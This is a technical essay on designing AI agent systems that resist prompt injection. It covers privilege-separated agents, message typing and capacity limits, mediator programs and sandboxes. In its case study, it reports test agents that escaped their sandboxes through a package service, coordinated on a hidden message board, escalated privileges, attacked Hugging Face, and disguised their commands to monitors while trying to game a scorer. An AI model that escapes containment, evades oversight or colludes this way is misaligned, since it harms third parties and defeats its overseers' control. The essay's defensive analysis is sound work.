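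The second system arranges meetings by e-mail. The undefended agent has the other person's messages and the user's calendar in the same context, so a hostile correspondent can ask it for the calendar. The defended design divides the work between three models. The quarantined agent reads the e-mails but can't see the calendar. It returns a list of proposed times, chosen from fixed one-hour slots, and stores the description of the meeting, such as its topic or video link, behind an opaque reference. The privileged agent sees the calendar and the proposed times, and either suggests other times or adds the meeting to the calendar. A third model writes the reply from the user's original request and the times passed to it.

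To detect leaks, the researchers put a secret marker in every calendar entry of 200 invented people, whom they paired for 100 negotiations. The undefended agent leaked the marker in 63 of 100 attacked negotiations, and the defended agent leaked it in none.

This design still has two smaller weaknesses. First, each reply reveals some of the user's free times, so a correspondent who keeps rejecting suggestions can learn a good deal about the user's week. Second, when the privileged agent adds a meeting to the calendar, the software inserts a description that a stranger wrote. If the agent reads that entry during a later negotiation, the stranger's text enters its context. The calendar tool should therefore show the agent only the times, or keep such descriptions behind references permanently.

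The third system repairs bugs. In the first version, the quarantined agent studied the bug report and a read-only copy of the code, then returned line numbers and the faulty file's position in a sorted list of the repository's files. A small conventional program checked the format and added limits that the developers had set, such as the maximum size of a repair. The privileged agent then opened the file, edited the code near those lines and ran the project's tests.

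In May 2026 Jacob and colleagues published a revision, *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, with a richer message. The message contains the type of bug and a list of code regions, each with a role. For example, a region may be code that calls the faulty part, code that the faulty part may call, or helpful context.

| System | What the privileged agent learns from the untrusted text | Tasks completed without and with the restriction (%) | Attack success without and with the restriction (%) |
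|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two integers per review | 21.8 and 22.4 | 31.7 and 0 |
| Calendar | A list of one-hour slots | 90 and 91 | 63 and 0 |
| Bug repair, first version | A file number and line numbers | 49.7 and 14.6 | 94.3 and 0 |
| Bug repair, revised version | A bug type and a list of code regions with roles | 68.3 and 45.0 | 98.9 and 0 |

The rates were zero because the design included no field that could carry the injected sentences. Jacob and colleagues measured the rates mainly to confirm that they had built the systems correctly. The tests don't cover reports that give a false location.

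### Why bug repair loses the most

The shopping and calendar agents get their goal from their user. The stranger contributes only information, such as an opinion of a product or a free hour on Tuesday, and a number can express most of it. In bug repair, the stranger's text also defines the goal. Suppose a stranger reports that a program should accept dates before 1970. The line that rejects them may look correct and deliberate, so an agent that knows only the line's location has no reason to change it. The bug-repair tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues that accepts a repair only if it passes the project's tests for the requested behaviour. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the missing description.

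With the revised message, the defended agent fixed 66 per cent as many bugs as the undefended one, up from 29 per cent in the first version. The undefended agent's fix rate also rose, from 49.7 to 68.3 per cent, so other changes between the versions may account for part of the gain. The new fields plausibly helped too, because an agent that sees how other code calls a function can often infer what the function should do, and a bug type narrows the search.

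A developer could try to recover more of the loss by adding further choices, such as "should return an empty result instead of an error". Each new choice helps only with the bugs the developer foresaw, and somebody has to write and test a new schema for every kind of task. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable format can be hard to find. A company with one bug-repair agent can do this work, but the maker of a general assistant can't prepare a schema for everything its users might ask.

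### A short hint in ordinary language

Three of the same researchers later tried a looser form in *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which lets the quarantined agent send a short free-text message at each step. The paper calls this agent the Explore Agent and the privileged one the Safe Agent. The two have nearly the same instructions and see the same record of earlier steps, but only the Explore Agent can read the untrusted material, and only the Safe Agent can act.

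The idea comes from residual coding, a method of video compression. A video encoder and decoder can both predict the next frame from the previous ones, so the encoder sends only the difference between the prediction and the real frame. The Explore Agent similarly has the Safe Agent's findings so far, so it can send only the fact needed for the next step. If a bug report has three pages of description and the Safe Agent has already opened the right file, the hint might be "Fails only for 29 February". Once the Safe Agent has reproduced the fault, it may need no more hints, and the Explore Agent doesn't have to send any.

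Hu and colleagues state the aim as a choice of hint *H* that achieves

minimum *D*(π_safe(*T*, *H*, *I*), π(*T*, *U*, *I*)), subject to length(*H*) ≤ *b*.

Here *T* is the trusted material, *U* the untrusted material and *I* the record of steps so far. The function π gives the next action of the undefended agent, which sees all three, and π_safe gives the next action of the Safe Agent, which sees the hint in place of *U*. *D* measures how much the two actions differ, and *b* is the hint's maximum length. The best hint within that length is the one that makes the Safe Agent act as if it had read everything.

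The software approximates the aim of this formula without solving it, by prompting the Explore Agent for missing facts relevant to the next action. For bug repair, the Explore Agent also writes the command it would run, which is never executed, and judges whether the Safe Agent could arrive at the same command without help.

The formula also has no term for security. If the untrusted text contains an injection that would take over the ordinary agent, the hint that best satisfies the formula makes the Safe Agent follow the injection too. All the protection has to come from the length limit and any other safeguards the designer adds around the Safe Agent.

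Hints could be at most 100 characters long for bug repair and for the customer-management and finance tasks from the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark, and 200 characters for AgentDojo. The software cuts or blocks longer hints. A separate language model then checks each hint and returns 1 if the text looks like an injection, in which case the software withholds the hint. For bug repair, the Safe Agent's prompt also instructs it to treat hints as untrusted background information and not as commands.

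The design's security depends on the assumption that attackers can't easily write a short injection that gets past the detector and persuades a leading model. Hu and colleagues base this on their experience that attacks still succeed against recent models, but mostly long attacks that gradually weaken the models' resistance. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering instead of plain orders to ignore earlier instructions. This partly supports a length limit, because an elaborate deception takes space. But a single false statement about a bug can fit in 100 characters, and a detector that looks for commands may not flag it.

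### Results of Twin Agent

The bug-repair test used 232 issues from SWE-bench Lite. The researchers added an instruction to each issue, either to write a secret code to a file or to delete a file. One comparison system allowed no communication between the two agents. For AgentDojo, the comparison system was CaMeL.

| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
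| Bug repair, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2 | 97.0 |
| | No communication | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9 | 41.5 |
| | CaMeL | 30.9 | 0.0 |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9 | 0.1 |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0 | 10.0 |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0 | 3.3 |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7 | 26.7 |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3 | 3.3 |

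Hints of just 100 characters raised bug repair from nothing back to the level of the undefended agent. This is the paper's strongest result, because typed messages had reduced performance most on bug repair. Hu and colleagues suggest that a shorter, cleaner context may even improve performance, but the difference of 1.3 percentage points is three bugs out of 232 and could easily be chance. They did not test typed messages on the same bugs with the same model, so the two designs cannot be compared directly. Both designs also treat the repository as trusted, so in a project that accepts code from strangers, a hostile comment in a source file would reach the privileged agent.

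CaMeL completed half as many AgentDojo tasks as Twin Agent, partly because the researchers cut its maximum retries from ten to three to save computation. They reported that it usually completes about 35 per cent, which would still be far below Twin Agent's result. The comparison used AgentDojo's standard attacks, which were written without knowledge of Twin Agent, so the results are weak evidence about the difference in security. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the Safe Agent has to withstand any attack that fits in the hint. Some of the attacks that the researchers wrote specifically for Twin Agent succeeded.

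Twin Agent completed more tasks than the undefended agent in three of AgentDojo's four settings, with the largest gains in travel (from 40.0 to 55.0 per cent) and banking (from 43.8 to 56.2 per cent). In the fourth, Slack, it completed 14 tasks instead of 19 (66.7 per cent, down from 90.5), a loss that the average obscures. A likely reason is that many Slack tasks involve passing on the contents of a message or web page. The Safe Agent receives those contents only through the hints, and 200 characters are too few for a whole page. An opaque reference would suit these tasks better, because the Safe Agent could send the page without reading it.

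The DecodingTrust-Agent results come from only 60 tasks, so the remaining attack success rate of 3.3 per cent means attacks succeeded on two tasks for each model. With GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded on four fewer tasks than against the undefended agent.

Twin Agent runs two models at every step, and a bug repair cost about twice as much as with the ordinary agent. Many companies would accept that cost for the added security. The lack of a formal guarantee is harder to accept for a system with valuable privileges. The paper calls Twin Agent secure by design because the hint is the only untrusted input to the Safe Agent, while acknowledging that stronger attacks might defeat it. The architecture guarantees that untrusted text has no other route to the Safe Agent, but whether a hint can do harm depends on how the two language models behave.

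### How many bits a message can carry

Hu and colleagues describe the choice of design as a problem of information flow. An attack needs to transmit more information than a useful message does, so the designer should set the limit between the two amounts. One can test this explanation by counting the bits in each form of message. A field with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits, and the capacities of independent fields add up.

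In a repository with 2,000 files, a message might describe a code region by its file, one of 8 roles, and two line numbers of up to 1,000.

| Message | Possible values | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| File | 2,000 | 11.0 |
| Role | 8 | 3.0 |
| Two line numbers | 1,000 × 1,000 | 19.9 |
| One region in total | 16 billion | 33.9 |
| Ten regions | (16 billion)¹⁰ | 339 |
| 100 printable characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 |

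The list of ten regions can carry about half as many bits as the hint. The real gap is probably smaller, and the list may even carry more, because most strings of 100 characters are not English, and a hint that a model can understand uses only part of the capacity. The hint is more dangerous despite the similar capacity because it can contain an instruction, and the typed message has no field for one.

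A hostile quarantined agent could encode the instruction "delete the tests" in four code regions, because its 16 characters need at most 105 bits and four regions carry 136. The privileged side would receive four file numbers, four roles and eight line numbers. It would open those files at those lines and find nothing useful. To recover the instruction, it would need to know the encoding and have a reason to decode it. The same words in a hint need no decoding, because a language model reads them as English and may act on them.

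Types therefore resist injection mainly because of how the receiver interprets the bits, which determines what outcomes a sender can choose between. Capacity limits only the number of those outcomes. A single bit can do serious damage if it decides whether a payment goes ahead, while 34 bits that only select a place in the code can do much less. A designer should consider the worst value each field permits, as well as the number of values.

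The interpretation is most secure when a conventional program does it. If the mediator uses the file number to find the file and shows the privileged agent only the code, the number has exactly one meaning and the model never sees it. If the model reads the numbers itself, it will normally treat them as locations because its prompt describes them that way, but no program guarantees this. Assuming that a few small numbers won't mislead a model is still much safer than assuming that a short sentence won't.

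### Ranges, length limits and message counts

Jacob and colleagues initially argued that integers can't convey an instruction. This is reasonable for small integers but false in general, because any text can be written as a number. A 200-digit decimal integer carries 664 bits, slightly more than a 100-character hint. An integer field therefore needs a range based on its purpose. For example, a line number should not exceed the number of lines in the file, and a review score can run from 1 to 5. Decimal numbers need both a range and a fixed number of decimal places, because digits after the decimal point can also encode text.

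A list needs a length limit even if every item is small. Computers store letters as numbers, and language models have learned these codes, so a model might recognize a long list of integers as text and decode it. Jacob and colleagues' revised design caps the length of lists for this reason. Their first version had no cap in its format for line numbers.

The calendar agent shows how to restrict a list further. A week has 63 one-hour slots between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., more than enough to give each letter of the alphabet its own slot. A list with no limits on length, repetition or order can therefore spell out a message of any length. The mediator can prevent this by sorting the slots, removing duplicates and accepting at most three. Three different slots in calendar order carry about 15 bits, and the privileged agent loses nothing unless it needed to know which time the other person preferred.

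Fixed choices are safe only if a trusted person or program supplied the list. If the software builds the list from untrusted material, such as the subject lines of incoming e-mails, an attacker can write an instruction as one of the options. The same applies to file names in a repository that accepts contributions from strangers. The quarantined agent can send a file's position in the list instead of its name, but the privileged agent will still see the name if the software looks it up and displays it.

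An interface that limits what each message can say also needs to limit the number of messages. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a leak of this kind in CaMeL, though there secrets move in the other direction, from protected data to an outsider. CaMeL stops a plan that breaks a policy, and whether it stops can depend on a secret. Observing this once reveals a single bit, which most security methods tolerate. But CaMeL does not track information through the loop that retries failed plans, so an attacker who can trigger repeated retries, with a different question each time, can learn the whole secret. A 256-bit key would take 256 attempts, while a limit of ten attempts would restrict the leak to about ten bits.

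Twin Agent's 100-character limit also applies to each hint, and the Explore Agent can send a hint at every step. A repair that takes 50 steps could deliver up to 5,000 characters, and earlier hints stay in the Safe Agent's record. The detector checks each hint as it arrives, so it could miss a meaning that is clear only when several hints are read together. A designer who uses short hints should also limit their total length over the whole run and have the detector read all the hints so far. A typed bug location usually crosses the interface once per report, so the total is much easier to control.

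### Choosing the form of a message

The choice of form depends first on whether the privileged agent needs to see the value to decide what to do next. If it doesn't, an opaque reference is safest and can stand for a document of any length. If it does, closed types (bounded numbers and fixed choices) are better when the designer can list the acceptable answers before anyone reads the untrusted material. Short text is for cases where nobody can foresee what the answer will look like.

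| | Opaque reference | Closed types | Short text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable task | Forward a report to a colleague | Book a meeting or locate a bug | Repair a bug whose expected behaviour only the report describes |
| What a hostile source can choose | The contents of the value | Any permitted answer | Any words within the limit |
| What security depends on | Software that keeps the value away from every privileged model | Ranges, length limits and options that are tolerable when wrong | A model and a detector that resist short injections |
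| Main cost | Fails when the next step depends on the value | A schema for each kind of task, and lost context | About twice the running cost, and no guarantee |

Most tasks need more than one form because their values serve different purposes. The calendar agent has to compare times, so those cross as fixed choices. It can enter the meeting's description without reading it, so the description crosses as a reference. A similar division might work for the Slack tasks that Twin Agent failed, with a short hint to help the Safe Agent choose the recipient and a reference for the text. Designers should choose the form for each field separately, since a single free-text field can undo the protection of all the others.

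When an interface allows short text, the receiving agent's privileges matter more than the exact length limit. Hu and colleagues varied the limit between 50 and 200 characters on 20 of the bugs and found that longer hints improved the repairs but also made attacks more likely to succeed. No limit in that range was both fully useful and free of risk, so a designer should assume that a hostile hint will occasionally work and consider what the privileged agent could then do. An agent that can only propose a patch for a maintainer to review can do limited harm, so the gain in repaired bugs may justify the risk. An agent that can publish software or move money should receive closed types instead, even if that leaves some tasks to people.

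A bug-repair system can also start with the strict form and relax it only when necessary. The privileged agent first tries to fix the bug from a typed message giving the bug type and the code regions. If the tests still fail, the quarantined agent writes a hint of up to 100 characters, which a maintainer reads before the privileged agent does. The maintainer can read the hint in a few seconds, much less time than checking the whole report would take, and has to do so only when the first repair fails.

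## Building the mediator

A list of permitted values protects nothing until a program outside the agent enforces it. In the bug-report system, that program takes each message from the quarantined agent and decides whether the privileged agent will receive it. Simplified, it might look like this:

```
def accept_location(raw):
    if len(raw) > 300:
        return refuse(raw, "too long")
    message = strict_parse(raw)     # None if a field is missing, extra,
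    if message is None:             # repeated or of the wrong type
        return refuse(raw, "bad format")
    path = FILES.get(message.file)
    if path is None or message.bug_type not in BUG_TYPES:
        return refuse(raw, "not on the list")
    if not 1 <= message.line <= count_lines(SNAPSHOT[path]):
        return refuse(raw, "no such line")
    record(message)
    return Location(path, message.line, message.bug_type)
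```

The maintainers supply the list of files, the list of bug types and a read-only snapshot of the code before the quarantined agent reads anything. The `refuse` function logs the message and passes nothing to the privileged agent. These checks are easy to write, but it is harder to decide where the program should run, what else it should be able to do, and what should happen when it breaks.

### A separate program with named operations

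The mediator has to run where the agent can't change it, either under a different user account or, for a very capable agent, on a different machine. Its settings need the same protection as its code. Anthropic learned this from vulnerability reports it received between mid-2025 and January 2026, three of which concerned code that Claude Code ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded a project whose settings file contained a command to run automatically. Claude Code read the file at start-up, before it asked whether the developer trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the developer has said yes. A mediator can avoid the problem by taking its rules only from a place that neither the agent nor anyone whose content the agent reads can write to.

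A separate mediator can still be too general. If it inspects and forwards complete requests from the agent, whoever writes its rules has to foresee everything a request could do at the other end. A mediator can instead offer named operations, for which the agent supplies a few values and the mediator composes the request. In OpenSSH, for example, the child process can ask the monitor for a signature but can't choose how the monitor produces it. An agent that needs a software library could similarly call `get_package(name, version)` and let the mediator choose which server to contact.

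The theft of files from Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own servers shows how much a relay can let through. Anthropic had thought of its list of permitted internet domains as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function the domain offers, which in this case included uploading files to other people's accounts. The repaired proxy is still a relay, but it lets less through. It checks the session's token and blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf.

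Named operations take more work to maintain. Somebody has to write one for each thing the agents need, and an agent that needs something else has to do without it until somebody adds an operation for it.

### Checking what the receiver will use

Many model providers offer structured output, which uses constrained decoding to make a model's answer follow a schema. The mediator should still check the answer. The feature constrains only what the model writes, but the message comes from the agent's side of the boundary, where a program that the agent started could have written it. A length limit can also cut an answer off. Finally, a schema can require a line number to be a positive integer, but only a program with access to the code can check that line 412 exists.

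The check protects the receiver only if both interpret the message the same way. When a field appears twice in a message, some programs use the first value and others the last, so a checker could approve line 12 while the receiver opens line 900. Codex had a similar fault, in which its safety check and PowerShell interpreted a marker differently. The function above rejects repeated fields and builds a new `Location` from the values it has checked, so the privileged agent never receives the original text.

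File paths need similar care because a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, can lead out of a permitted folder. Anthropic therefore advises following every link and then checking the resulting path.

A value can also change between the check and its use. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that guards against this. Suppose a confined program asks to connect to an address stored in its own memory. After a supervisor reads and approves the address, another part of the program could replace it before the kernel reads it again to make the connection. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the original request never goes ahead. When one program starts another, the kernel has to reread the arguments, so Sandlock first freezes everything that could alter them, and refuses the request if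 it can't.

### Credentials, shared storage and reach

The mediator should hold the credentials for the privileged system and use them when it carries out an operation, so that the agent never has them and can't leak them. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store. The virtual machine that runs the agent's code gets a token with reduced rights that works for one session, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's credentials. Each agent should also have its own token for the mediator. If many agents share one, nobody can tell which of them sent a request, or cut off one without cutting off the rest.

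The mediator also must not give agents shared storage that they can write to. Even an empty folder can carry a message in its name, such as "need answer to question 19". A mediator that keeps files for agents should give each run a private area and delete it when the run ends.

An agent that takes over the mediator gains the mediator's permissions. The bug-report mediator only has to read a snapshot of the code and send one kind of message, so it can run without internet access or permission to edit files. If it runs with administrator permissions because that made it easier to install, an agent that takes it over through a flaw in its parser gains those permissions too.

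### Refusals and failures

A mediator fails closed if it refuses anything it can't check, including when it crashes or can't read its own rules. For instance, Sandlock won't start on a version of Linux that lacks the protections it relies on, even though it could run with weaker ones.

Failing closed interrupts people's work. Anthropic at first ran all of Claude Cowork's agent inside a virtual machine, so users couldn't use the agent at all when the machine failed to start. It later moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Claude can still answer and help find the fault when the machine won't start. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts which files and network connections any code the agent runs can use.

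The mediator should log every refusal, since an agent looking for a way around a limit will often fail several times before it succeeds. The log has to be accessible to the people who watch for trouble but not to the agent. Strong isolation can make their monitoring harder. Corporate customers asked Anthropic why their security software could not see inside Claude Cowork, and the reason was that the virtual machine containing the agent also kept the software out. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

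### OpenAI's package service

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes through a mediator and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the agents in containers that could not contact public package registries directly. Many tasks required software packages, so OpenAI let the agents use JFrog's package service, Artifactory, which it hosted on its own network. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, this arrangement was meant to reduce direct access to the outside and make installation more reliable.

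Besides handing out packages, Artifactory fetches them from outside servers on request, keeps copies for later users, stores files, and lets administrators add plugins that run commands. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) point out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it also isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

Agents began using the storage as a message board. OpenAI's timeline dates the first file an agent wrote there to April 20, although the report's narrative begins on May 8 with a training task that depended on documents the agent could not reach. On May 12, an agent with a similar problem left a note asking others to upload a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and started leaving their own. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the service, so they did not have to exploit any flaw to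 do this.

By May 26, agents had found out how to reach the internet through Artifactory's fetching function by making it send requests to outside addresses. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. It is another case of a confused deputy, since Artifactory used its own network access for a purpose the agent had chosen. Some workloads were also allowed to use a web cache that fetched internet pages under central rules. Also on May 26, agents used this cache and access tokens that Hugging Face users had publicly exposed to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

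On June 26, agents exploited a new flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They then installed plugins and could run commands inside the service until it failed on July 4.

OpenAI had four internal warnings before it understood what was happening.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
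| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network, and responders traced it to an evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board and stepping stone | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Artifactory had failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found an unauthorized user and plugins | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
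| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity requests linked to Artifactory | Responders began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later |

The repair in early July removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6. Early on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent loaded a page from a public bug tracker. The message board returned the same day. This time the agents wrote their messages as directory names, which required only the permissions needed to install packages.

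Responders had identified the board on June 27. But OpenAI reports that when it repaired the service, the leaders of the incident response were not aware of the board or of how important the agents' communication was. They treated the event as a break-in at one service and resumed the tests once they had closed the entry points they knew of.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of the tasks have never been solved, and some of these may be impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used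 the main board between July 8 and 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

On July 10, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's processing servers disclose credentials and then run commands. By July 13, they had run code on 41 server processes, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to the benchmark, according to a statement quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

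Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on July 16, before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts had helped connect the signs of an intrusion. The staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so they ran an open model on their own machines.

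Hugging Face's servers opened files from strangers while holding credentials for the company's production systems, so a flaw in file handling also exposed those systems. Mediators can have the same weakness. A server that processes files from strangers should have only the credentials it needs to return its result.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. After the alert on July 19, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On July 20, the two companies compared evidence and realized that they were probably investigating the same incident.

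The accounts differ on why the agents attacked, though the motive makes little difference to the mediator's design. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already compute the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by improper means. This conclusion is less certain than the investigators' counts, because the three of them had only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which they say were often unreliable.

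The agents' false belief also led them to tamper with their own records. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent at some point disguised which command it was running. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both can be true if a log accurately records a command that did something other than what it appeared to do. A mediator avoids this ambiguity for the requests it handles, because it logs the operation it carried out itself.

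### Decisions that would have helped

| What went wrong | Decision that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Agents exchanged notes through stored files and directory names | Give agents no shared writable state |
| The service fetched outside addresses that agents had chosen | Offer named operations instead of relaying requests |
| Agents turned a credential shared by many workloads into an administrator's | Keep credentials on the mediator's side |
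| Agents added plugins that ran commands in the service | Offer named operations, with administration on a connection agents can't use |
| The service read one request in two ways and stored an agent's file under a trusted name | Check exactly the form that will be used |
| Agents went from the service to the machine beneath it and to stored secrets | Limit the mediator's own reach |
| The evaluation continued after the alert of June 27 | Fail closed |
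| Failed attempts on July 6 came before a successful one on July 8 | Log every refusal, and have someone act on it |

The request that was read two ways was part of an attack on OpenAI's own systems that began on July 9. OpenAI found no sign that another workload had run the substituted file. But on July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the shared cache, and used them to become administrators again.

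Running the mediator separately would not have helped, because Artifactory already ran apart from the agents. Rechecking structured output would not have helped either, because the agents sent Artifactory ordinary web requests.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues as a security engineer that this was a familiar failure. OpenAI had isolated the agents from each other but let all of them reach one component with network access. OpenAI's report puts more weight on unexpected coordination and previously unknown vulnerabilities. Horatau is right about the message board, which required no vulnerability. The internet access is a harder case, because agents kept finding new flaws in the service after OpenAI had repaired the old ones. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, observes that JFrog's release notes for one version credit OpenAI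 with eight flaws. Blocking known flaws could not have kept up, but the agents only needed to install packages, so most of the functions that contained the flaws should not have been in the service.

A narrow replacement would offer a single operation. The agent supplies a package's name and version, and the mediator returns the file if the package is on an approved list. Staff copy the approved packages in beforehand over a separate connection, so an agent's request never causes external traffic.

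Copying the packages in advance also closes two smaller leaks. If the list contains 4,096 packages, each request can carry log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits to anyone who sees it, and the operator of a public registry would see every request the mediator forwarded. If the mediator instead copied each package only when an agent first requested it, another agent could tell from a fast reply that someone had already asked for that package. But agents can't install a package nobody foresaw. They can ask for it, and somebody can review it before a later run.

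This design would have left the agents a far smaller program to attack. They would still have had a reason to look for other routes, because the impossible tasks would have stayed impossible.

### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI blocked the research containers' access to Artifactory, then removed the service from that environment. It also required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack.

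The new architecture has two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. OpenAI is adding controls to prevent a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service for specific tasks. That service is now the permitted route out, so it needs the scrutiny that Artifactory did not get.

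OpenAI also expanded its use of monitors that examine agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff of concerning activity within 30 minutes. If the teams it pages can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. This rule applies failing closed to staff as well as software, and it would probably have stopped the evaluation of June 27. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that assessment after studying the incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of attack.

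A later incident suggests that the automatic stop was still missing. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet examined the allegations. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint describes a training run on September 20 in which an agent escaped its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people intervened. By October, OpenAI had paused tool-use training and evaluation for its most capable models until stricter safeguards are ready, according to *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

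### Three designs in use

Anthropic contains each of its three main agent products differently, depending on where the code has to run and how well the user can judge what the agent is doing. Sandlock offers a fourth approach, which lets developers confine individual commands.

| Design | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can reach | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing on the user's computer | Anthropic's server isolation |
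| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, no network by default | The operating system, and a user who understands commands |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user selects and permitted internet domains | The virtual machine software and the network proxy |
| Sandlock | A restricted process on the user's computer | Listed folders, addresses and kinds of web request | The computer's own kernel and a small supervisor |

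The sandbox in Claude Code reduced the number of permission prompts by 84 per cent, because the agent can work inside it without asking. But a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, and a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can get it to run a command without them. The first version of Claude Cowork had no component with the authority to make exceptions. This is the safer choice for a mediator, because an agent can't persuade anything on the machine to lift the restrictions.

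Cowork also narrows access to files. The agent's access to a user's folder can be read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The last suits an agent that edits documents, since it can add a new version but can't delete the folder's contents.

Anthropic put Cowork's repaired proxy inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from any others. This is a compromise, since an agent that took full control of the virtual machine could also attack the proxy. Of the six main isolation mechanisms that Anthropic lists for Cowork, only two operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive such a takeover. Anthropic has also moved the user's local tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the computer. Each tool server is a privileged service that the agent can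 call, so it needs its own row in the inventory of paths.

Anthropic warned against custom components because its own proxy had failed. A narrow mediator still needs some custom code, because its operations are specific to one job. But the designer can use established software for the isolation and keep the custom part small.

Sandlock, for example, divides the work between the kernel and a supervisor. The kernel enforces every rule that the developer can settle in advance, such as which folders a program may read. The supervisor handles only decisions that depend on values known only at run time, such as the address in a connection request. It looks up the numeric address of each permitted domain name once, at the start, and keeps using that address, so redirecting the name later has no effect. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of code in total, including features unrelated to these checks.

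The division also keeps the protection fast. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds when a program starts, and port rules that the kernel enforces add no delay to network requests. When the supervisor handles the messages, a short exchange takes 55 microseconds instead of 20, which is negligible next to a call to a language model. To control which pages a program may request over an encrypted connection, the developer has to make the program accept Sandlock's certificate so that a local proxy can read the traffic. Otherwise the rules can restrict only the address the program connects to.

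Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on ten simple cases, such as reading a forbidden file or contacting an unlisted address. It handled all of them correctly, but nobody in these tests was trying to break it. Sandlock also assumes that the kernel has no exploitable flaws, and its developers recommend a small virtual machine when hostile workloads from different customers share a system. On July 19, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to get from an Artifactory container to the machine beneath it. For agents this capable, Sandlock is better used as a layer inside a virtual machine.

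Sandlock can also split a task into stages joined by a pipe, a one-way channel that carries one program's output to the next. A developer could put the quarantined agent in a stage without network access and the privileged agent in a stage that can't open the untrusted files. The kernel would then enforce this separation. But Sandlock doesn't restrict what the first stage writes into the pipe, so a mediator still has to check the message.

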